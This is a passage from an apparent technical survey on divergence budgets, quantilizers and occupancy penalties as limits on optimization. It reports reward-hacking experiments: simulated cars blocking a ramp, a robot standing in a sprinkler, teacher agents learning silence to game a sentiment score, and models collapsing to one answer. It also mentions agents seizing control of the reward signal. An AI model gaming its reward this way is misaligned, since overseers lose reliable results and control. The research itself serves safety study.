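| KL, averaged under the optimized policy | Expected sum, at most Tκ | 0.095 | Both policies' action probabilities along the optimized policy's trajectories |
| KL, averaged under the reference policy | Expected sum, at most Tκ | 0.63 | The same along the reference policy's trajectories, so old records can serve |
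| Rényi divergence of order 2 | At most Tκ, if the limit holds at every history | 0.0016 | A limit for every history, since samples easily miss the large ratios |
| Maximum divergence | At most Tκ, if the limit holds at every history | 0.0000027 | The largest ratio for any action at any history, which quantilizers and best-of-n limit by design |
| Total variation | At most 1−(1−κ)^T, if the limit holds at every history | 0.63 | Both policies' full action distributions at every history |

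Limits that protect better leave less room to optimize. If a score counts heads in 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the reference policy averages 500. Under the table's limits, the agent can raise the average to 522 with either kind of KL, to 516 with order-2 Rényi divergence, to 501 with total variation and to 500.5 with maximum divergence. Total variation works poorly here because it allows little improvement and still permits the disaster in most runs. Order 2 looks attractive because it gives up about a quarter of the gain that KL allows, and its bound on the disaster is nearly 60 times lower.

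All of these calculations need the reference policy's probabilities, which usually come from a model trained to imitate people. KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so an agent that stays close to the model may not stay close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action and the model takes it 1% of the time. An agent identical to the model has zero divergence from it, and the people's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the people is infinite.

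An imitation can also make the divergence too large. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate expert demonstrations of simulated movement tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Away from the demonstrations, the spread of the networks' predicted actions fell to nearly zero. The KL divergence between two bell curves includes the squared gap between their averages divided by twice the reference curve's variance. So if an agent's action differs from the predicted one by 0.1, that term is 0.5 nats when the reference has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5,000 nats when it has one of 0.001. The agent is then under strong pressure to copy predictions that no data support. In their tests, a reference model whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations solved the problem.

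### Budgets per token, per response and per update

In a language model, the choices are tokens (word fragments written one at a time), and the history is the prompt plus the text so far. Limiting divergence at each token therefore limits the divergence of the whole response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves this for a system that switches between two models. The system uses the first model's next-token distribution when it is within ε nats of the second's, and otherwise uses the second's. Over a whole response, the system's divergence from the second model is at most ε times the expected number of tokens it draws from the first. *TeamTR* (2026), on training language models to work in teams, shows that if the average divergence per token is limited, a message's divergence is at most that limit times the maximum message length. A limit of 0.01 nats per token and a maximum length of 2,000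 tokens allows up to 20 nats of divergence, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million message almost certain.

Most limits now in use apply to a single update. Training alternates between generating responses and adjusting the model, and the limit keeps the adjusted model near the version that generated the responses. *TROLL* (2025) does this with a hard limit, replacing each next-token distribution with the nearest one whose KL divergence from the previous policy is within the limit. The chain rule then bounds the divergence over a whole response, for that update, by the per-token limit times the number of tokens.

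The more common method is clipping, which removes the incentive to push a likelihood ratio further once it leaves a set range. This discourages large changes but doesn't cap them. Developers disagree about whether to clip single tokens or whole responses. *EPIC* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip by token, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip by response.

These researchers are mostly concerned with stable training rather than rare disasters. They use responses from the older version to estimate how much an update will improve the model, and the estimate gets worse as the two versions diverge. For responses of 4,096 tokens with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence per token, Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that the classical bound on the estimate's error is 1,677. Their own best bound, which assumes a total of 0.01 nats per response, is 8.2. This is much smaller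 but still too large to guarantee anything, because the reward never exceeds 1. The per-token limit alone allows a total of 0.41 nats. Because the divergence is averaged over the older version's responses, that total would let the probability of a response rise from one in a million to about one in three.

Several recent methods account for accumulated drift. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that equal limits for all tokens are too loose early in a response, where a change affects everything that follows. They tighten the early limits and cap the weighted average of the total variation over every prefix (the response up to a given token), so earlier drift leaves less room for the next token. Halving that average halves their bound on the estimation error. *EPIC* gives every prefix a KL budget proportional to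 its length.

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards a whole trajectory if its average divergence per token exceeds a threshold, with a recommended default of 0.05 nats. It measures the divergence at each token over two outcomes, the token the model produced and any other token. By the data-processing inequality, this can only understate the true divergence. In one long run, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates without this check but kept improving with it. Because the threshold applies to the average, the total divergence allowed grows with length, reaching 100 nats over 2,000 tokens at the default setting. The check also only selects the data for an update, so the updated model can still produce a response that was discarded.

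Limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total distance from the original policy, because each update is measured from the policy just before it. Three updates of 0.01 nats each can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 2.7%. The final policy is then about 0.25 nats from the original, although the three updates sum to only 0.03 nats.

A guarantee relative to the original model requires measuring divergence from a fixed reference. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, penalize each token's divergence from such a reference and relax the penalty in passages where the model is uncertain and more exploration may help. They call this a thinking budget, but it does not cap divergence. Cohen and colleagues set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of total divergence from the original model over an entire 256-token conversation. Under the 10-nat limit, anything the agent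 does in every conversation must have had a probability of at least 1 in 22,026 under the original model. They advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token, because 10 nats can be spread evenly at about 0.04 per token or concentrated almost entirely in the first few tokens.

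## Measuring the states reached instead of the actions chosen

Suppose a walker starts at zero and takes one step left or right at a time. Under the reference policy, each direction has a 50% chance. A policy optimized to reach positions further right steps right 55% of the time, a divergence of 0.005 nats per step from the reference. After 400 steps, the chance of being at least 40 places to the right is about 2.6% under the reference policy and about 52% under the optimized one.

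The small lean has a large effect because it always points the same way. Unbiased steps mostly cancel, so the reference walker's typical distance from zero grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The lean moves the average position by a tenth of a place per step. After 100 steps, both distances are 10 places. After 400 steps, the reference walker is typically 20 places from zero, while the lean has moved the average position by 40. After 10,000 steps, the distances are 100 and 1,000 places.

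By the KL chain rule, the walker's total divergence after 400 steps is 2 nats, which allows a probability of up to about 71%. The total is therefore an adequate warning here, but the divergence of a single step is not.

But the total divergence can also overstate the risk. Suppose the same walker is on a circular track with ten positions. After 10,000 steps its divergence is 50 nats, enough to permit almost any disaster. But in the long run both policies spend a tenth of their time at each position, so the lean makes no difference if harm depends only on the walker's position. This suggests measuring where a system spends its time instead of how it chooses its actions.

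### Occupancy

The occupancy of a state is the share of time that a policy spends in it. Most researchers weight early steps more heavily, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s)$$

The factor 1−γ makes the shares sum to one. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps account for about 63% of the weight. A finer version counts pairs of states and actions.

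Now let c(s) be the hidden harm of spending one step in state s, and let M be the largest ratio of the optimized policy's occupancy to the reference policy's. Then

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,c(s)\;\le\;M\sum_s d_\rho(s)\,c(s)$$

This is the guarantee for a single choice, applied to states instead of actions, and the factor M doesn't grow with the number of steps. If the pharmacist's refrigerator is overfull 1% of the time and M is 3, the agent's is overfull at most 3% of the time, whether it places ten orders or a thousand. However, a limit on each order doesn't ensure that M is 3, so the designer has to impose the limit of 3 on the states directly.

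### Kosoy's quantilal policy

Kosoy worked out in 2018 how to choose the best policy when the harm is unknown. Her setting has a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, with known probabilities. Each state has a known reward R(s) and a hidden penalty c(s), zero or more. The agent knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under the reference policy. It looks for the policy with the best result against the worst penalty that fits this description:

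$$\max_\pi\;\min_{c}\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big[R(s)-\eta\,c(s)\big]$$

Here η sets how much the penalty counts. To find the worst penalty, imagine an adversary who chooses it. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some state, the adversary can put a penalty of 100 there and still keep the average at 1. An agent that spends 5% of its time in that state then pays 5 on average, which is the ratio of the two occupancies. So the adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state with the highest ratio. That ratio is the exponential of the maximum divergence between the occupancies, and the agent's problem becomes

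$$\max_\pi\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R(s)\;-\;\eta\,e^{D_\infty(d_\pi\|d_\rho)}$$

As with single actions, a policy that visits a state the reference policy never visits has no guarantee.

A natural choice for η is the average amount by which the score overrates states under the reference policy. The value of the objective is then a lower bound on the agent's true reward. For instance, if the score overrates states by 0.02 on average under the reference policy and the largest ratio is 5, the agent's true reward falls short of its score by at most 0.1 per step on average.

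For a single choice, the solution is an ordinary quantilizer. Over many steps there is no such simple rule, because an agent has to pass through some states to reach others and so can't divide its time among them freely. The best policy may also need to choose actions at random, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. With the discounting above, though, the best policy can depend on the current state alone.

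Kosoy proves that an algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time. In terms of occupancies, the reward is a linear function and a limit on the largest ratio is a set of linear inequalities, so standard linear programming applies. But the time is polynomial in the number of states, which can be enormous. A stockroom with 50 drugs, each at one of ten possible levels, has 10^50 states.

The most important assumption is that harm is additive over states. Suppose the pharmacist runs out of insulin on ten scattered days in a year, and the agent runs out for ten days in a row. If every day has equal weight, the two have the same occupancy, so M is 1 and they count as equally harmful under the guarantee, even though their effects on patients are very different.

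A designer can fix this by including more of the past in the state, such as the number of days since insulin was last in stock, but this makes the limit stricter. In the earlier example of 20 coin flips, suppose the state is just the latest flip. The 0.5-quantilizer spends all its time at heads and the reference policy spends half, so M is only 2. If the state also counts consecutive heads, the ratio for 20 in a row is 1,048,576. When the state contains the whole history, only one path leads to each state, and the ratio is again the full product of the ratios for single actions. Measuring states therefore helps only if the designer can safely leave some of the history out of them.

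### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports the main experiments on limiting occupancy. It considers a score that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of the reference policy but may be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for this score earns less true reward than the reference policy.

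Their guarantee uses the χ² divergence between occupancies, which is the average ratio under the optimized policy, minus one. (One plus this quantity is the exponential of the order-2 Rényi divergence.) Let r be the correlation, G the improvement in true reward over the reference policy and S the improvement in the score, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(S-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_\rho)}\Big)$$

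With r = 0.8, S = 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the same score improvement takes a χ² divergence of 3, the bound is slightly below zero and doesn't guarantee any improvement. As in Kosoy's setting, the policy must stay within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits. Even when a better policy exists, it may be impossible to raise the bound above zero. A designer who optimizes the bound can then avoid reward hacking but can't be sure of improving the true reward.

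Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The score is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. Without a limit, a car stops on the ramp for good and blocks everyone behind it, so that highway traffic can keep moving fast.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the score leaves out their political cost.
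- In a simulation of diabetes patients, the policy gives insulin. The score counts its price, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler where every tomato appears watered.
- A chatbot is trained on a small reward model, with a much larger one standing in for the true reward.

The table compares penalties on the divergence of actions with penalties on the divergence of occupancies. For each method, it gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better.

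| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| States only, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
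| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the clearest. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range, much as in the walker example. Penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the penalty on states and actions achieved about 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty on states and actions achieved only 11% of that gain. In traffic, it did only slightly better than the penalties on actions, and the penalty on states alone did worse than the penalties on actions.

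These are also best cases, because the researchers chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't see. The results depend heavily on that strength. In traffic, setting the penalty on states and actions to a quarter of its best strength gave a median of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. The χ² penalty on actions was similarly sensitive.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing the average divergence of actions can't guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, the agent can leave a good state for a bad one and never return. If the reference policy leaves with a 1% chance per step and the optimized policy with a 2% chance, the divergence is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. But with γ = 0.99, the share of time spent there falls from a half to a third in the runs that involve these two states.

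The proof fixes the penalty first and then chooses a task long enough that the penalty fails. This is a problem for penalties on the average divergence per step, but it doesn't rule out a cap on the total divergence of the trajectory. By the data-processing inequality, such a cap also limits the divergence of the states reached, because the probability of reaching a state is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it.

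When a chatbot writes a single response, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancies equals the discounted sum of the divergences at each token. The two approaches can give different results when a language model uses tools, because different sequences of commands can leave a server in the same state.

### Later tests

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that policies trained with the original method still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never reached, where the penalty should in theory be unlimited. They traced the problem to the network that estimates the occupancy ratios, which the original code trained too little. Training it more greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results.

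They also replaced the original bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the score. In the example with r = 0.8, S = 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. Policies trained on this objective had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original method, and competitive true rewards. The correlation is still a guess, and the guarantee may not hold if that guess is wrong.

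The other paper, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026), questions whether a suitable penalty strength exists at all. In each of four gridworlds, it compares a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the score and a policy trained on the true reward, and checks whether any strength would rank the true-reward policy first. Suppose the reference scores 2, the true-reward policy scores 4 at a divergence of 2 from the reference, and the exploiting policy scores 10 at a divergence of 3. No strength would work in this case, because the penalty per unit of divergence must exceed 6 for the true-reward policy to beat the exploiting one, but must be below 1 for it to beat the reference.

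In one of the gridworlds, no penalty strength worked in any of ten runs. In another, the share of runs with a suitable strength ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the type of divergence and how the researchers derived the policies. Opryshko and colleagues, who propose a rival method, ranked finished policies and did not retrain any with the occupancy penalty, so this is not quite a failed replication. The starting points also differed. In the original tomato experiment, the reference policy had learned from the true reward and then took a random action 10% of the time, so a much better policy was close by. The approach probably works best when the designer has a reference policy that needs only modest improvement.

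### Estimating where a policy leads

A practical advantage of measuring actions is that anyone who knows both policies can compute a trajectory's likelihood ratio without understanding the environment, because the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel. They don't cancel in a ratio of occupancies, because many paths lead to the same state. Finding that ratio requires running the policy or predicting which states it will reach.

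The experiments ran their policies in simulators, but a hospital that ran its agent for a year to see which states it reached would already have suffered the harm. Predicting the states instead requires a world model, quite possibly the one whose errors made the limit necessary. Suppose the pharmacist has spoiled stock on the shelves 1% of the time. Because of its error about refrigerated drugs, the agent's world model might also predict 1% for the agent when the true rate is 10%. The calculated ratio would then be 1 instead of 10. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the agent knows the transition probabilities.

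Real data help, but not much with rare states. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios with a discriminator, a network trained to classify which of the two policies produced a given state and action. In a check on the glucose task, its estimates were close to the exact values. But if the reference policy visits a dangerous state once in a million steps, a sample of 100,000 steps will miss that state about 90% of the time. If the agent visits it once in 10,000 steps, the state appears about ten times in the agent's sample and probably never in the reference sample. Those samples aren't enough to distinguish a true ratio of 100 from one of 10 million.

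To keep training stable, the original method also caps the penalty for any one state and action, and it drops the top and bottom 1% of ratios when it estimates the overall divergence. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but the part that depends on the data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as many samples. The bound also averages the error over the states the reference policy visits, so errors in rare states barely affect it. Liu and colleagues leave open how to treat rare and unseen states.

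An irreversible event can be especially hard to detect from the share of time it occupies. Suppose an explosion takes one step of a 1,000-step run, and the agent causes one in every run while the reference policy causes one in a million runs. With equal weight on every step, the explosion takes up 0.1% of the agent's time. If the agent otherwise matches the reference policy, the KL divergence between their occupancies is only about 0.013 nats. The maximum ratio between the occupancies is a million, which would expose the problem, but estimating it from data would require observing a state that the reference policy visits once in a billion steps.

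Discounting further reduces the weight of late events. All four simulated control tasks used γ = 0.99, which gives an explosion at step 1,000 about 0.00004 times the weight of one at the start.

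## How an optimizer can spend a whole-trajectory budget

A cap on a trajectory's total divergence from the reference policy lets the agent use most of that budget in the first few steps. This is dangerous when the reference policy is a learned imitation of people. After those steps, the imitator may assign high probability to the agent's new behaviour, so continuing it would add almost no divergence.

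### Paying once for a change of behaviour

Suppose a person chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and an imitator has watched thousands of these choices. Then a red light comes on for the first time, so the imitator has no record of how the person chooses while it is on. The imitator is 99.9% confident that the person will keep flipping the coin, but it gives a 0.1% chance that the person always picks heads while the light is on.

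An agent scored by the number of heads picks heads every time, and the imitator treats each pick as evidence about how the person behaves. It assigns the always-heads rule a probability of about 50% after 10 heads and 99.9% after 20. The first 20 heads use 6.907 nats of the agent's budget, and all later heads together use about 0.001 nats, however many there are. Measured against the person's actual coin, each head uses 0.69 nats, so 1,000 heads use 693 nats.

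A budget of 7 nats therefore lets the agent pick heads forever. No single choice looks extreme, because the probability of heads at most doubles. A cap on maximum divergence would not prevent this either, because the likelihood ratio stays below 1,000 for every sequence. Even a quantilizer with q = 0.001 that ranks the imitator's complete 20-flip sequences would produce 20 heads every time.

### The theorem about novel situations

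Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction. It assigns a prior weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, to every computer program that could have generated the record so far. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No real computer can run it, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

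The proof starts with an event E that has never happened before, such as the red light or a first delivery from a new supplier. Take any program that fits the record. A second program behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for a plan with a high predicted score and follows it. The second program is longer than the first by at most

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d\ \text{ bits}$$

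Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the score, and K(E) is the length of the shortest one that recognizes the event. The third term describes the search's threshold for accepting a plan, which is the target value v times the probability that the imitator ξ assigned to the history h. The constant d covers the code for the search and doesn't depend on the event or the plan's length.

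Both programs made the same predictions until E happened, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. The second program therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Since every program in the mixture has such a partner, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight predicts the high-scoring policy π* once E happens. For any sequence of later actions a,

$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)\quad\text{and so}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\log 2$$

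Switching to π* therefore uses at most Δ bits (about 0.69Δ nats) of the budget, however long the agent follows it. The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser bound. In the red-light example, Δ is about 10 bits.

The argument depends on nearly optimal policies having short descriptions. In this formal setting they do, because "search for whatever scores highest" is a short instruction, even if the resulting plan is intricate. A score that adds up rewards also has a short description. The third term is harder to assess. Cohen and colleagues note that v can be adjusted to a simpler number, though this may mean accepting a plan further from the optimum.

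A plan counts as nearly optimal here if the agent's own world model gives it a high score, so such a plan may well exploit the model's errors. A high score doesn't by itself show that a plan is harmful, but Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that nearly maximal reward tends to require something bad, such as seizing control of the reward signal. If so, a safety budget should at least keep the agent away from nearly maximal reward.

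If its score doesn't require early action, the agent can copy the imitator, which uses none of its budget, until some simple new event occurs, and then spend the whole budget. The event doesn't have to be dramatic. The hospital agent could order exactly like a pharmacist 637 times and start ordering differently at order 638, when the new supplier's first catalogue arrives.

The theorem doesn't show that a 10-nat budget fails, because 10 nats are only about 14 bits, and a search procedure with Bayes' rule takes at least hundreds of bits in any ordinary programming language. The theorem is much more worrying for the hospital agent's 2,303 nats a year.

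### Why more training data barely helps

A longer record makes the imitator more accurate in situations the record covers. As the record grows, some of the simple events that could have served as E also occur, so the remaining ones take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

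The proof uses the arrival of step number T as its event. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing T, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. For example, after a trillion steps, the agent has still not reached step 10^100, which is easy to describe. Such a step may lie far beyond the agent's working life, so on its own the proposition is weaker in practice than it sounds. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer for realistic numbers. Ignoring small overheads, picking out one step among a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one among a million takes about 20. A thousandfold longer record therefore adds at most about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the description of this kind of event.

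Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. More data would help if it included the new situation. For example, a few recorded choices under the red light would have shown what the person does there.

Capping total variation instead of KL divergence would be worse, because the agent could follow its highest-scoring plan in a small share of runs without waiting for a novel event. A finite KL budget at least rules out actions to which the reference policy assigns a probability of exactly zero, but an open-minded imitator very rarely assigns zero probability to any action.

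### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model also tends not to rule out simple behaviour. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A small classifier rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the rating was the agent's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

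The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then built the budget into the agent's network, which set how much of the remaining budget to spend on each token. Three agents had 20 nats for the whole conversation and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

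The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are short enough that many fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents used most of the budget needed for silence in the first few turns, after which the base model predicted that the silence would continue. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns, which again used budget roughly once. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for the change of spacing or complete silence, but they still used nearly all of it to move toward empty replies, with moderate success.

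GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first of each pair, with margins of error between two and five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

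The researchers then doubled the length to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same and trained the agents further. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. If the divergence had been spread evenly, halving the average per token should have made the teacher behave more normally.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat agents were more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates, even though they stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody can compute the probabilities of the process that produced the data.

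The experiment supports the part of the argument about imitation. A predictive model left some probability on a simple behaviour that people rarely show, and training made that behaviour permanent while using little of the budget. But the experiment didn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple. Silence was probably close to optimal for this reward, but that isn't why it is simple. Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian, and Cohen and colleagues consider both the model and the training too weak to confirm the theory directly. Language models also tend to continue any repeated pattern in a text, which could produce the same decline in budget use without the theorem's reasoning about novel events. With seven runs, one opening transcript and one reward, the result is best read as a demonstration that training can make such a behaviour permanent within a small budget.

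Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a related failure in three other language models in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. Accuracy often rose at first and then collapsed, and eventually a model would give the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. A model could raise its reward by making a few answer tokens more likely, whatever the question. Training stayed stable when the researchers prevented it from directly adjusting those tokens. This fits the idea that optimization concentrates on a short, simple change, though the study did not test a divergence budget.

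Developers may now rely less on such penalties than in 2024, when Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the KL penalty, citing the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models.

### Spending the budget on extreme scores

An optimizer can also spend its KL budget on a few rare runs instead of a few early steps. Suppose the score is the sum of a light-tailed true value and a heavy-tailed error. The results of Kwa and colleagues imply that a tiny KL divergence can then raise the average score without limit but can barely change the average true value, so almost all of the gain is error.

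For example, suppose that under the reference policy the probability is one in a million for a score near 1,000 and one in a trillion for a score near 1 million. Raising the first probability to 1 in 1,000 adds about 1 to the average score and uses 0.0059 nats of the budget. Raising the second to 1 in 10,000 adds about 100 and uses only 0.0017 nats. So the agent gains more by shifting probability further into the tail, where the errors are largest.

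Kwa and colleagues don't think every KL-regularized system will end up there. Under an ordinary penalty, training is more likely to raise both the score and the divergence, and the true value may rise too. They are more concerned about fixed caps. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits use more divergence, so an agent at the cap has to reduce divergence elsewhere. Once the average score is very high, giving up quality lowers the score less than exploiting errors less often would.

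If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Bounding the score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. The sentiment rewards in the teacher experiment were between 0 and 1, so heavy tails can't explain the silence.

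In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion for an optimizer that keeps the top fraction of options, as a quantilizer does. They assume that the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of it. If the error follows an exponential distribution, keeping a smaller fraction eventually stops helping. If it follows a power law, the true value of the selected options first rises and then falls sharply as the fraction shrinks.

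Their rule of thumb is that, with power-law errors, selecting less than a fraction of about √(1/r² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where r is the correlation between score and true value over all options. When r is 0.99, this threshold is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require an r of 0.99995, so a score can look excellent on ordinary actions and still be too unreliable for a 0.01-quantilizer.

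Rényi divergence protects better against this kind of spending. In the example above, the order-2 divergence is about 0.69 nats for the first change and 9.2 nats for the second, so the more extreme exploit no longer uses less of the budget. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a Rényi budget of any order above 1 limits the gain in average score for a broad class of heavy tails. The class doesn't include power laws, such as the one in the example.

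They also trained a small language model with a reward made artificially heavy-tailed by raising it to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. To approximate the true reward, they used a stronger reward model that played no part in training. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings typically rose and levelled off. But every run used the same penalty coefficient, and for a given policy a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall.

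Changing the divergence does not solve the red light problem, where even the maximum divergence from the imitator was below 7 nats. Solving it requires changing the reference policy.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates probabilities. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose. It learns only from the person's choices, so it never treats an agent's own actions as evidence about the person.

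When the red light comes on, the plausible models are the fair coin and the always-heads rule. The lowest probability either model assigns to heads is 0.5, and the lowest for tails is zero, so the imitator asks for help half the time. If the person then flips tails, the always-heads rule is ruled out.

With this imitator as the reference policy, a divergence budget again limits how far the agent can diverge from the person, as the designer intended. As long as the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. An ordinary imitator can't guarantee this because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. With a 10-nat budget, an agent measured against the ordinary imitator can pick 1,000 heads in a row in every run, while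 an agent measured against the person can do so in at most about 1.5% of runs.

The guarantee requires the true model to be among those the imitator started with, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. It also depends on a threshold α for how unlikely a model can become before the imitator drops it. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a million, an α below 10^(−8) gives at least a 99% probability that the imitator never drops it.

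An imitator this cautious asks for help many times. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum over all time, so requests become rarer. But with two actions and the numbers above, their bound on that sum is about 5 × 10^31. An imitator could ask at every step for more steps than there have been seconds in the age of the universe and still satisfy it. In a small simulation, the imitator asked far less often than the bound allows. It stood in for a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, and it started with about half a million possible models of her. In 20 runs it asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left.

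The plausible models can disagree about everything, so there may also be no policy that always acts and stays within the budget. The optimizer must then be free to decline and hand the decision to a person. Cohen and colleagues expect such a system to perform somewhat better than people but not to reach the full potential of superhuman planning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an earlier reward-seeking agent that consults a mentor. It proves that the agent's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's while the agent asks for help less and less. For complex environments, the paper gives only informal arguments that the agent would do significantly better than some mentors.

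Nobody has tested a budget measured against the pessimistic imitator on a language model, because Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to approximate that imitator. Training several models and taking the lowest probability among them might be a start, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. Models trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction about a new situation, and their agreement would then not trigger a request for help.

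## Privacy accounting and the conditions for square-root growth

If each step has a cap on its maximum divergence, the total over a trajectory can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Privacy researchers face the same problem when they answer many questions about one set of records. They found that under certain conditions the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, with a small chance that it exceeds this rate. Some weak optimizers meet these conditions, but quantilizers generally don't.

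### Differential privacy

Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have diabetes. Anyone who already knows every diagnosis but one could work out the last one from the exact count, so the hospital adds random noise. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published answer. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

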